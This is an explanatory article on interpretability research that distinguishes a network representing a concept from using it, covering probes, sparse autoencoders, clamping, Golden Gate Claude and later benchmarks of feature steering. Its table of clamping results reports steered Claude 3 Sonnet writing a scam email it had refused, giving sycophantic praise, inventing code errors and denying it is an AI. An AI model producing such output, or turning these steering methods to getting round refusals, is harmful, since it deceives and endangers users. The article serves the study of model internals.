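# Representing a concept versus using it: causal interventions on interpretable features

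## What is the difference between representing a concept and using it?

Mechanistic interpretability studies the numbers a neural network computes between input and output, and how they produce its behaviour. Much of the work concerns language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have found that patterns in these numbers often match concepts people have names for, such as a bridge, a rhyme or a false statement. A match shows that the network contains information about the concept, but not that it uses that information. Researchers try to find out whether it does by changing the pattern while the network runs and checking what happens to the output.

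### Layers, positions and directions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long. All the numbers a network computes while it processes an input are its activations. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. At every token position, each layer reads the current list, computes an update and adds the update back in. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's work in two steps (leaving out a rescaling operation):

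h′ = h + attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between token positions, so the list at "it" can include information from an earlier noun. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

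Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream equals the starting list of numbers plus everything the earlier layers have added. A later layer's output may or may not depend on a given part of that sum, so a network can contain information that it doesn't use.

A list of d numbers is also a point in a d-dimensional space, called activation space. A direction in that space is a vector v of length one, also written as d numbers. The dot product h·v (the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists) measures how far the activation h lies along v. Directions that mix many entries are easier to interpret than single entries, since one entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction, with h·v large when the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation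 that fails in some cases, where a concept lies on a curved surface or spans several dimensions.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and labels

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from a model's activations. To train one for truth, a researcher runs the model on sentences labeled true or false, saves the activations h at one layer, and fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for true sentences and negative for false ones. If the probe also does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the concept is decodable at that layer, and w gives a direction for it. Another method, difference in means, takes less computation. It finds a direction by subtracting the average activation on inputs without the concept from the average on inputs with it.

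Probe accuracy can overstate how well a model represents a concept. For example, a probe for parts of speech may memorise which words are nouns. Researchers usually correct for this with a control task, in which they give every word a random label and train a second probe to predict those labels. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, count a concept as decodable only to the extent that the real probe outperforms the control probe.

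For a probe, someone has to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list. It is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and fᵢ is that feature's non-negative activation, which the SAE computes from x. Training rewards a close reconstruction and penalises large feature activations, so most fᵢ are exactly zero on any one token. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three such dictionaries trained on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and their sum accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

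A feature has no name after training, so a person or another language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and writes a short description, called a label. Templeton and colleagues labelled one feature "Golden Gate Bridge" based on passages about the bridge. They separate two conditions that a label should meet. The concept should be reliably present when the feature is active, and changing the feature's activation should produce related behaviour. The texts used to write a label are evidence only about the first condition, so the label may or may not fit what the feature does later in the model.

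### Four ways to intervene

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations h while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Clamping holds one feature's activation at a chosen value whatever the input. Ablation removes a feature or component by replacing its activation with an uninformative value, often zero or its average over many texts.

Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the model computed on a different input. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the researcher saves activations from the prompt "The Louvre is in", inserts some of them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether the score for "Paris" rises relative to the score for "Rome".

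### Three claims of increasing strength

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests, to show which claims different kinds of evidence support.

The weakest claim is that refusal is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict from the activations at some layer whether the model will refuse. This correlation would also hold if an earlier layer had computed something else, such as that the request mentions weapons, and that had caused both the pattern at the probed layer and the refusal. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which concerns models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. For example, the height of a mug that the robot should pick up is weakly decodable if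 a probe reads it correctly on scenes like those in its training set. It is strongly decodable if the same probe stays correct, without retraining, after someone alters the scene so that the height changes. Strong decodability rules out many accidental correlations, but it doesn't show whether the robot's movements depend on the signal.

A stronger claim is that changing the representation changes behaviour. Probing cannot establish this because it requires an intervention. If adding a direction makes the model refuse more often, a common cause further upstream cannot fully explain the effect, since the researcher changed the activation and left everything upstream alone. According to Joshi and colleagues, the result supports the claim that intervening at this place changes refusal under the conditions tested. They call a successful steering direction a control handle.

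The strongest claim is that the model uses the representation, meaning that its computation relies on this pattern to produce its output on ordinary inputs, without intervention. Changing the output by steering the pattern doesn't establish this, because steering can push the activations into a state that no ordinary input would produce. The later layers may then respond to that state in a way that plays no part in normal operation. A researcher also needs evidence about natural variation, for instance that the effect carries over to new kinds of input and stays specific to the concept.

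Papers often blur these distinctions. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supported. This was a pilot count, and it depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which only some readers take as causal. Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem to unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

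These claims are ordered by strength of evidence, but a representation can satisfy a stronger claim and still fail one test of a weaker one. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports such cases for function vectors, which are directions that make a model carry out a task such as naming a country's capital. On that task, with a Llama base model, steering scored 0.88. The logit lens, which passes a mid-layer activation directly through the model's output step to see which tokens it makes most likely, scored 0.056. A trained probe is more flexible than the logit lens and might have found the information, so one method's failure to detect a concept is not enough to conclude that the concept is absent.

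During training, a model can also become less specifically sensitive to a concept while the concept stays just as decodable. Wang and colleagues followed 12 concepts through 19 snapshots of two small Pythia models. Probe performance mostly rose and then levelled off. They also measured how much the prediction error's sensitivity to small changes was concentrated along each concept's directions. For several concepts, including part of speech, this measure peaked early and then declined, though it stayed above zero.

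### A network with two hidden numbers

A network small enough to check by hand shows that a hidden unit can represent a concept without affecting the output. The input is a concept c that is either 0 or 1. The hidden state holds two copies of it, h = (h₁, h₂) = (c, c). The output is y = 2·h₁ − 1, so y is −1 when c is 0 and 1 when c is 1.

| Intervention | y when c = 0 | y when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
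| None | −1 | 1 |
| Set h₂ to 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Set h₁ to 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Patch in h₂ from the other input | −1 | 1 |
| Patch in h₁ from the other input | 1 | −1 |
| Add α(1,1)/√2 to h | −1 + √2·α | 1 + √2·α |

A probe that outputs 1 whenever h₂ exceeds one half is correct on every input, so c is perfectly decodable from h₂. But h₂ is causally inert. Setting it to 0 does not change y, because the output formula does not contain h₂. Setting h₁ to 0, by contrast, fixes y at −1 for every input. Probing cannot distinguish the two copies because they always hold the same value.

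Now suppose the researcher does not know the formula and looks for a direction by difference in means. The average state is (1,1) when c is 1 and (0,0) when c is 0, so the direction, scaled to length one, is (1,1)/√2. Adding α times this direction raises h₁ by α/√2, and therefore raises y by 2·α/√2 = √2·α. With α = √2, the state for c = 0 becomes exactly the state for c = 1 and the output flips. The steering experiment succeeds completely, even though half of the direction's squared length lies along h₂, which has no effect on the output. A push of the same size along h₁ alone would have raised y by 2α, about 41% more. The experiment therefore shows that the direction contains something the network responds to, but not that every part of the direction matters.

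Real models look similar to the toy network. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measured how strongly the output of four open language models responds to small movements in different directions of the residual stream. The response was concentrated in roughly 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the available dimensions. Difference-in-means directions moved the output more than random or probe directions did. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the responsive directions, the median effect of steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell by only 3%. Much of what an ordinary probe picks up seems to be like h₂, which helps detect the concept but is nearly useless for steering. Unlike in the toy network, the responsive directions in real models changed from one context to the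 next, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may matter on another.

A small change to the toy network shows that intervening on a representation can change the output even when the network never relies on that representation. Let the output be y = 2·h₁ − 1 + max(0, h₂ − 1). On ordinary inputs h₂ is 0 or 1, so the added term is always zero and ablating h₂ still has no effect. But clamping h₂ at 3 raises y by 2.

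### Necessity and sufficiency

In this literature, a representation is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. It is sufficient if adding it alone produces the behaviour in a run where the behaviour would not otherwise occur. In the original toy network, h₁ is both necessary and sufficient. Without h₁, y can never be 1, and copying h₁ from a run with c = 1 into a run with c = 0 is enough to make y equal 1.

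A component is often necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary, and Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why. If the toy network uses an OR gate, y = 2·max(h₁, h₂) − 1, each hidden number is sufficient but not necessary. When c is 1, setting either number to 0 leaves the output at 1 because the other copy still carries the value. When c is 0, raising either number to 1 flips the output. With an AND gate, y = 2·min(h₁, h₂) − 1, each number is necessary but neither is sufficient alone.

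With the OR gate, a researcher who ablated one hidden number at a time would find no effect from either and might conclude that the network uses neither, although its answer depends entirely on those two numbers. Language models contain similar redundancy, including components that take over a function only when another component fails. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that unchanged performance after a removal does not prove that the information was unused. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding one direction reliably switched the language in which several models wrote, but removing that direction did not completely erase the language's identity, which suggests that the models also encode it elsewhere.

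Necessity can also be read more strictly, as a claim about a single input: if this representation had been missing on this prompt, the output would have been different. Joshi and colleagues point out that an average effect over many prompts does not settle whether such a claim is true, and that the claim has a definite meaning only if one specifies what else in the network stays fixed.

### The philosophers' sense of "representation"

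In machine learning, any intermediate activation counts as a "representation". Philosophers of cognitive science generally require more. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adapts three of their conditions to language models. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory and leaves the exact definition to rival accounts. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a similar list and illustrates it with a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Someone navigating with the map uses only the information about the streets, so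 the map represents the streets and not the ink.

On this view, h₂ in the original toy network carries perfect information about c but does not represent it. It cannot misrepresent c either. For Harding, an activation misrepresents a property when it causes the rest of the system to treat the input as having a property it lacks, and h₂ has no effect on the rest of the network.

Harding also turns the condition of use into a test, which reduces the information that the activations carry about the property, leaves them otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the system does its task worse. The first step is difficult because nobody knows in what form the later layers read the information. Harding therefore uses probes as substitutes for the later layers and removes whatever any successful and plausible probe could read. The toy network shows why a single probe is not enough. Erasing only what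 a probe on h₂ can find leaves the output unchanged, which would wrongly suggest that the network does not use c. If what every probe can find is erased from both numbers, y is always −1.

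## What did turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature show?

The best-known attempt to test a feature's label by intervention used Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model that Anthropic released in March 2024. Anthropic's interpretability team had already used an SAE to extract readable features from a one-layer transformer, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a large commercial model. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that it did. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the model's middle layer, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The SAEs' training data was text, with no images and none of the user-and-assistant conversations on which Anthropic had fine-tuned the model.

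The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from the largest SAE. Templeton and colleagues tested its label separately against their two conditions, specificity and influence on behaviour.

### Where the feature activates

To measure specificity, the researchers collected roughly 1,000 activations of the feature and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well the feature's label fitted the text, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones included text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments.

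The feature responds to more than the bridge's English name. Templeton and colleagues ran the model on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In every case, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also activated on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had not been trained on activations from images. The researchers found it harder to measure how reliably the feature activates when a text is about the bridge, because they had no unbiased way to generate such texts.

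All of this concerns only what the feature responds to. Like h₂ in the toy network, it could still be causally inert.

### How clamping works

The SAE's reconstruction of an activation x, written SAE(x), misses part of x. Calling the missing part the error, x = SAE(x) + error(x). To clamp feature i at a value c, the researcher replaces the term f_i(x)·d_i in the reconstruction with c·d_i, leaves the other terms alone and adds the original error back. Only one term has changed, so the result simplifies to

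x′ = x + (c − f_i(x))·d_i

The later layers then run on x′ instead of x. Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature at every token position. Clamping adds the amount needed at each position to bring the feature to c, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount everywhere.

If the later layers received only the incomplete reconstruction, the output might change even with no feature clamped. With the error restored, setting c equal to f_i(x) gives back exactly x, so any change in the output comes from the clamp. But the clamp doesn't change any information about the bridge in the error, which is a bigger problem for removing a concept than for adding one.

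Templeton and colleagues give strengths as multiples of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data, so "10×" means c is ten times that maximum. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, compares the same form of clamping with plain addition.

An invented example shows how large such a change can be. Suppose the feature's usual maximum is 5 and the state x has length 60. Clamping at 10× that maximum sets c to 50. If the prompt has nothing to do with bridges, f_i(x) is 0 and the clamp adds a vector of length 50. If that vector is at right angles to x, the new state has length √(60² + 50²) ≈ 78 and points about 40 degrees away from the old one. About 41% of its squared length lies along the feature's direction. Adding the feature at its usual maximum of 5 would have turned the state by only about 5 degrees, with less than 1% of its squared length along that direction.

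Distortions of this size occur in steering experiments. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) pushed the states of a small Qwen model 1,000 units opposite to one feature's direction. This made the states about 1.5 times as long and turned them by about 50 degrees.

### What changed in the model's answers

Templeton and colleagues clamped a range of features while the model responded to short prompts:

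| Feature | Strength | Prompt | Usual response | Response with the clamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10× | Question about the model's physical form | It has none | It is the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5× | Best way to a shop down the street | Walk | Walk across the bridge |
| Code error | 3× | Correct code that adds 1 and 2 | No error | An invented error message |
| Code error | −5× | The same code with a misspelled variable | An error message | 3, as if the code were correct |
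| Addition | 5× | Code that multiplies 1 by 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Scam emails | 10× | Request for an email asking for money | Refusal | A scam email |
| Sycophantic praise | 5× | User claims to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" | Correction | Extravagant praise |
| AI assistant | −2× | "Who are you?" | An AI made by Anthropic | "I am a person who is here to help you" |

Templeton and colleagues tested the code error feature the most carefully before clamping it. They first found it active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python function, then on the same misspelling in two other programming languages. It did not activate on "rihgt" in walking directions written in English, so it was not a general typo detector. It did activate on division by zero and invalid inputs, which are errors but not typos. When they clamped the feature to −5× and added a symbol that invited another line of code,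 the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected, though they caution that this depended on the details of the prompt.

The addition feature also had a fairly precise label. It activated on the name of a function that added two numbers, whether directly or by calling another function, but not when the function multiplied them. Clamping the feature on the multiplication code made the model answer 3 and describe the function as returning the sum of its inputs.

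### Golden Gate Claude

In the same week as the paper, Anthropic turned up the bridge feature in a version of Sonnet and made it available on its public website for 24 hours as Golden Gate Claude. The model brought up the bridge in reply to most questions. According to Anthropic, when asked how to spend $10, it would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic stressed that it had neither told the model to play a role nor trained it further.

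The demonstration made feature steering famous. It also added a little evidence. Members of the public chose the prompts, so the effect could not have depended on a few well-picked questions. But the demonstration involved only one feature, and Anthropic reported examples of the results rather than counts.

### How much the experiment supports

Templeton and colleagues call their steering results compelling evidence that their interpretations of the features match how the model uses them. In its announcement of the paper, Anthropic wrote that the features "causally shape the model's behavior" and are likely a faithful part of how the model represents the world.

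Part of this argument is strong because the result could easily have gone against the researchers. They labelled the bridge and transit features only from the contexts that activated them, then intervened where the features were inactive. A causally inert feature would have changed nothing, and a mislabelled one might have produced text about something else. The effects also differed by feature. Turning up the bridge feature led the model to talk about the bridge, and turning up the code error feature led to error messages. If a large intervention simply damaged the model, the damage should have looked much the same whichever feature they chose. These results are enough to make the bridge feature a control handle in the sense of Joshi and colleagues.

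However, a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" lets us predict only the subject of the altered text, not whether the model will recommend the bridge or claim to be it. Templeton and colleagues judged after the fact that each response fitted its label. They also chose the four features in their main demonstration because they were straightforward to interpret, and they say that these features are not representative. Mowshowitz (2024), in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, praised the work but asked how much of it was a demo and how much showed typical results. Bhalla (2024) counts Golden Gate Claude among several compelling qualitative results, but considers the link between interpreting a model and intervening on it tenuous in practice.

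A small comparison in the paper has a similar weakness. Templeton and colleagues took seven cases in which clamping a feature had worked and computed an alternative steering direction for each by difference in means, using only one or two examples of the concept. The alternative worked about as well in two cases and failed to steer usefully in the other five. This suggests that the SAE had found better directions than a handful of examples could provide. But they chose cases in which the features had succeeded, which biases the comparison in the features' favor, and they note that difference in means might do as well or better with more data.

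In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated the steering approach with publicly available SAEs for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They reproduced the basic effect but found it sensitive to the layer, the steering strength and the context. Success with selected features on Sonnet is therefore weak evidence of how often labels predict effects in general, which has to be measured systematically.

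#### Strengths beyond the natural range

Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp a feature outside the range it had shown on the SAE's training data to get interesting behaviour. They usually tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum activation on that data, and the strength needed varied by feature. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

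They suspect that such large values are necessary because clamping changes only one feature at a time, while a natural mention of a concept activates several related ones. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", for example, the five most active features include one for the word "bridge" in many languages and one for the names of landmarks. The clamped feature might have to make up for all the others. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't report setting the whole group to natural values to see whether the same behaviour appears. The later layers might therefore be responding to an extreme state through a mechanism they never use on ordinary text.

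#### What weak activations mean

The clamping results also leave most of the feature's ordinary activity untested. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 blog post, points out that the feature is usually active at low strength, and that at its median activation the paper's own scoring rates the text as irrelevant to the bridge. The post estimates by eye from the published graph that less than 10% of activations are high enough to fit the label. It compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", which is accurate in extreme cases but misleading about the rest. In practice, someone who used the code error feature to detect errors would get many false alarms at a low threshold and miss real errors at a high one.

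A commenter on the post argued that counting every activation equally is unfair, because removing small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones, and proposed weighting each activation by its size. Templeton and colleagues also argue that the largest activations affect behaviour most, and they suggest several reasons why weak ones fit the label less well. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence, the feature might activate weakly on related ideas, or the SAE might have separated the features imperfectly.

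Weighting by size seems right for judging a feature's main role, but clamping the feature at 10× its maximum is still a poor test of its weak activations, because the clamped value is so far above them. Clamping at a tenth of the maximum would test them better. In the invented example, that would add a vector of length 0.5 to a state of length 60. A change that small might well leave the wording of an answer intact, and a researcher would probably have to look for it in the next-token probabilities.

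#### From a sufficient push to ordinary reliance

The bridge experiment shows that turning the feature up to an extreme strength is enough to change the model's behaviour. It does not show that the model relies on the feature when it answers an ordinary question about San Francisco. A feature's effect when clamped can differ greatly from its normal role, as the scam email feature illustrates. That feature activates when the model reads a scam email, and Anthropic presumes that it normally helps the model recognise such emails and warn users about them. Clamping it at 10× made the model write a scam email, which is nearly the opposite of the feature's normal role if Anthropic is right.

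The negative clamp on the code error feature comes closer to testing whether the model relies on the feature, because the feature was active on a real bug and suppressing it made the error message disappear. But ablation would set c to 0, while a clamp at −5× goes past zero to a value the SAE never computes on its own, and pushes the state in the opposite direction. The model may have missed the bug because it lacked the error signal, or because the push acted as a signal that the code was fine.

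Some evidence from ordinary inputs suggests that the model uses the addition feature. When the model worked out the result of code containing an addition function, Templeton and colleagues found that this feature had one of the ten strongest attributions, which are gradient-based estimates of how much each feature contributed to the output. For other prompts, including a question about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, they set active features to zero and measured how the model's prediction changed. They report no such test for the bridge feature.

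## How often does a feature's label predict what steering it does?

To measure how often labels predict steering effects, researchers have to steer many features, score the results on a fixed scale and count the failures. Studies since late 2024 suggest that a label written from a feature's strongest activations poorly predicts what steering the feature will do, and that results are much better when features are chosen or labelled more carefully.

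### Social-bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2024, five months after the bridge experiment, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* reported the results of steering 29 features from the same SAE, all with labels about social bias or political views. The team ran every test on every feature so that it could also see effects on topics that a label didn't mention. Two multiple-choice tests measured general knowledge and biomedical knowledge. A third, the Bias Benchmark for QA, scored how much the model's answers relied on stereotypes about age, gender, disability and other categories. The remaining questions covered opinions on abortion and immigration.

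The team varied the steering strength from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, the model's knowledge scores stayed fairly steady between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range, so the team looked for effects on bias only within it.

Many of the effects matched the labels. When the team raised a feature labelled "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" from −5 to 5, the model chose anti-abortion answers about 50 percentage points more often. Raising "left-wing political ideologies" reduced those answers by 47 points. But the anti-abortion feature also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature with an immigration label changed them by only 3.9 points. A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although it doesn't necessarily activate on text about age.

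The gender feature's label, like "Golden Gate Bridge", names only a topic. A reader couldn't predict from it whether turning the feature up would make the model more biased or more careful, or how this would affect age bias. Anthropic concluded that there is no inherent reason for a feature's effect on the output to match the contexts that activate it.

These results are preliminary. The team estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples, so small differences may be noise. The team also steered the model both while it processed the question and while it answered, which may have changed how the model interpreted the question. In a small comparison, changing the model's opinions by prompting caused unintended effects of a similar size, so these effects may have as much to do with how the model's opinions are connected as with the features.

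### Good detectors can be poor steering directions

*AxBench* tests steering on a much larger scale, with 500 concepts for each of four layers in two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts come from the automatically written labels of SAE features on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features. For the detection task, each method has to distinguish texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. For the steering task, it has to make the model bring the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions.

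Another language model judges each steered answer and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of its three components is 0, the whole score is 0. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on half of the instructions, and reported the score on the other half.

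The table gives averages over the four layers. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen text with the concept above a randomly chosen text without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
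| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen for best detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting beat every form of steering, and difference in means beat the SAE features at both detection and steering. The last two rows matter most for the question of whether models use what they represent. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. When the researchers replaced each SAE feature with the one that best detected the concept in labelled examples, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917 but steering got slightly worse. If a feature's activations reliably predicted its effects, such a large gain in detection should have improved steering too.

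However, a low steering score doesn't always mean that the label was wrong. In an example from *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), turning up a "China" feature made Gemma answer a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The answer got 2 points for expressing the concept but 0 for following the instruction, so it scored 0 overall, even though the label had correctly predicted the effect. Golden Gate Claude would have lost many points in the same way. The overall score measures how useful a feature is for controlling a model, which is a stricter standard than whether its label predicts the effect.

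*AxBench* reports that Neuronpedia's automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract patterns, and it attributes some of the SAEs' poor performance to this.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain part of the failure by distinguishing two roles a feature can have. An input feature responds to a concept in the text the model reads. An output feature makes the model write about the concept. Many features that look relevant to a concept only detect it.

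To tell the two apart, they first apply the logit lens to the feature's direction, which gives a list of the tokens that the direction promotes most. They then compute two scores:

- The input score measures how well this list matches the tokens on which the feature is active.
- The output score measures how well the list matches what the model writes when the feature is steered.

Suppose a feature is active on the word "Gate" in "Golden Gate" and its direction promotes the token "Bridge". Its input score is low because the feature isn't active on "Bridge". Its output score is high if steering with it makes the model write "Bridge". Another feature might be active on every mention of a bridge and have a direction that also promotes "Bridge", yet barely change the text when used for steering. Someone who read only the activating texts would probably choose to steer with the second feature.

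Arad and colleagues found that features with high output scores steered significantly better, while features with high input scores were relatively ineffective. Few features score highly on both, according to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's summary of this work. Arad and colleagues tested only single features in the residual streams of Gemma 2 models.

#### Better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts by topic. For every feature, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well that share predicted each tag. They removed features with low output scores and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each forum. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with those features and scored the results by *AxBench*'s rules.

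On several forums, the selected features steered about as well as *AxBench*'s LoRA baseline, which had scored about 0.6 on this model, compared with 0.14 to 0.19 for the original SAE features. Prompting still did better overall, but most of its lead disappeared when Jørgensen and Hansen counted only the points for including the concept. When they tried 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, the results were about as poor as *AxBench* had reported.

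Most of the improvement remained when they left out the output-score filter. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' finding, because the remaining steps use only information about what activates a feature. Perhaps a feature active on a large share of the tokens in posts about baseball tracks the topic, while a feature active on a single word may only detect that word. If so, activations can predict a feature's effects when the evidence from them is good enough.

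The selection limits what this shows about ordinary features. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, for tags that occurred at least 50 times, and such tags tend to be simple, popular topics. Prompting also scored higher with these tags than with the Neuronpedia labels, so the concepts were probably easier. The method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a public set of SAEs.

#### How often randomly sampled features work

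Jedryszek and Crook (2026) estimate this more directly in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. They randomly sampled 300 features from an SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and had a language model label each one. They scored each label by how well another model could use it to predict where the feature would be active. Then they steered each feature on three prompts and had a judge rate whether the text had moved towards the labelled concept.

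Steering succeeded in 57 of 900 attempts, or 6.3%. The correlation between a label's score and the feature's steering success was 0.06, which is not clearly different from zero. So the labels that described their features' activations best were hardly better than the others at predicting the effects of steering.

How the SAE was trained made some difference. When Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights, about 90% of the features became inactive. Among the remaining features with a valid label, the success rate rose to 13.0% and the correlation to 0.14. But 115 of the 300 features sampled from this SAE had no valid label, so the two success rates aren't fully comparable. Jedryszek and Crook also steered every feature at the same strength, and some of the failures might have succeeded at a higher one.

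Even when capable AI agents select features carefully, those features distinguish concepts much better than they steer. In *SAESCIENTIST-BENCH*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts in a dictionary of 131,072. The agents could write test texts and see which features became active, but they could not steer. On a scale from 0 to 100 for distinguishing the concept from similar ones, the best agent's features scored 92.91 and features curated by experts scored 98.92. For steering, the scores were 31.47 and 57.75. The experts' features had an advantage because some came from public presets for steering, but they still steered much less reliably than they distinguished concepts.

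### Predicting side effects without a label

Labels often miss the side effects of steering, so Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict them from statistics that take little compute and don't use the label. These include how closely a feature's direction resembles those of other features, how often the feature is active together with them, and how strongly it directly affects the token scores.

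Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured two properties, stability and collateral spread. Stability is high when the same push changes the token scores similarly in every context. Collateral spread is the number of other features in a later layer that the push disturbs. The statistics predicted both moderately well, with rank correlations between measured and predicted values of about 0.4 to 0.6 for the main measures. A feature's activation frequency or typical strength alone gave much lower correlations.

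The statistic that best predicted collateral spread differed by model. In GPT-2 small, it was the feature's resemblance to other features, which makes sense because a push along one direction also moves the state along similar ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was the feature's direct effect on token scores.

Duan also tested whether the forecasts could help choose features. In GPT-2 small, the features with the best forecasts were more stable than those with the worst and disturbed fewer other features relative to the size of their effect. In Llama, they disturbed about a quarter fewer but were no more stable. A researcher can screen out some problematic features in advance, but has to fit the forecast to each model and can't count on the selected features being both more stable and less disruptive.

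### Labels that hold only at some strengths

Steering a feature more strongly can also change the kind of effect it has. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen object that researchers usually check a label by steering one feature at one typical strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, they vary the strength and compare single features with groups of features and with random directions.

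Their main example is a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that they labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active when the model denied having thoughts or feelings. When asked questions such as "Are you sentient?", the unsteered model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers. Turning the feature down reduced this to 3.1%, as expected from the label. But turning it up also reduced it, to 34.4% at a strength of 500 and to zero at 1,000. At 500, the model instead wrote like a contemplative philosopher and described itself as deep in introspection. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes when the feature is normally active, not what its direction does.

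The Qwen example is weaker evidence because only 12 of the 96 answers at a strength of 500 were free of repetitive wording. Moderately turning down a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result, with almost 90% of answers passing the test for repetition. This cut disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, which fits the label, but it also made the model speak as "we" in every answer, up from 5.6%.

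Other features behaved as their labels suggested. As steering strength increased, a feature labelled "humans creating art" steadily increased its associated vocabulary, until the text began to break down at the highest strength. A search through 50 Qwen features found no other clear case of a switch, but the strengths needed to change Qwen's style also damaged its text, so it is still unknown how common such switches are.

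### What a steering result needs as a control

A strong push in any direction can change a model's behaviour, so a steering experiment needs a comparison with random directions of the same size. Tan and colleagues build this into their score. A judge rates from 0 to 4 how relevant the text is to the concept, with steering (T_f), without it (T_base) and with a random push of equal length (T_random). The steering score is

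100 × (T_f − max(T_base, T_random)) / 4

with negative values counted as zero. A feature gets credit only for what it adds beyond the better of the two comparisons.

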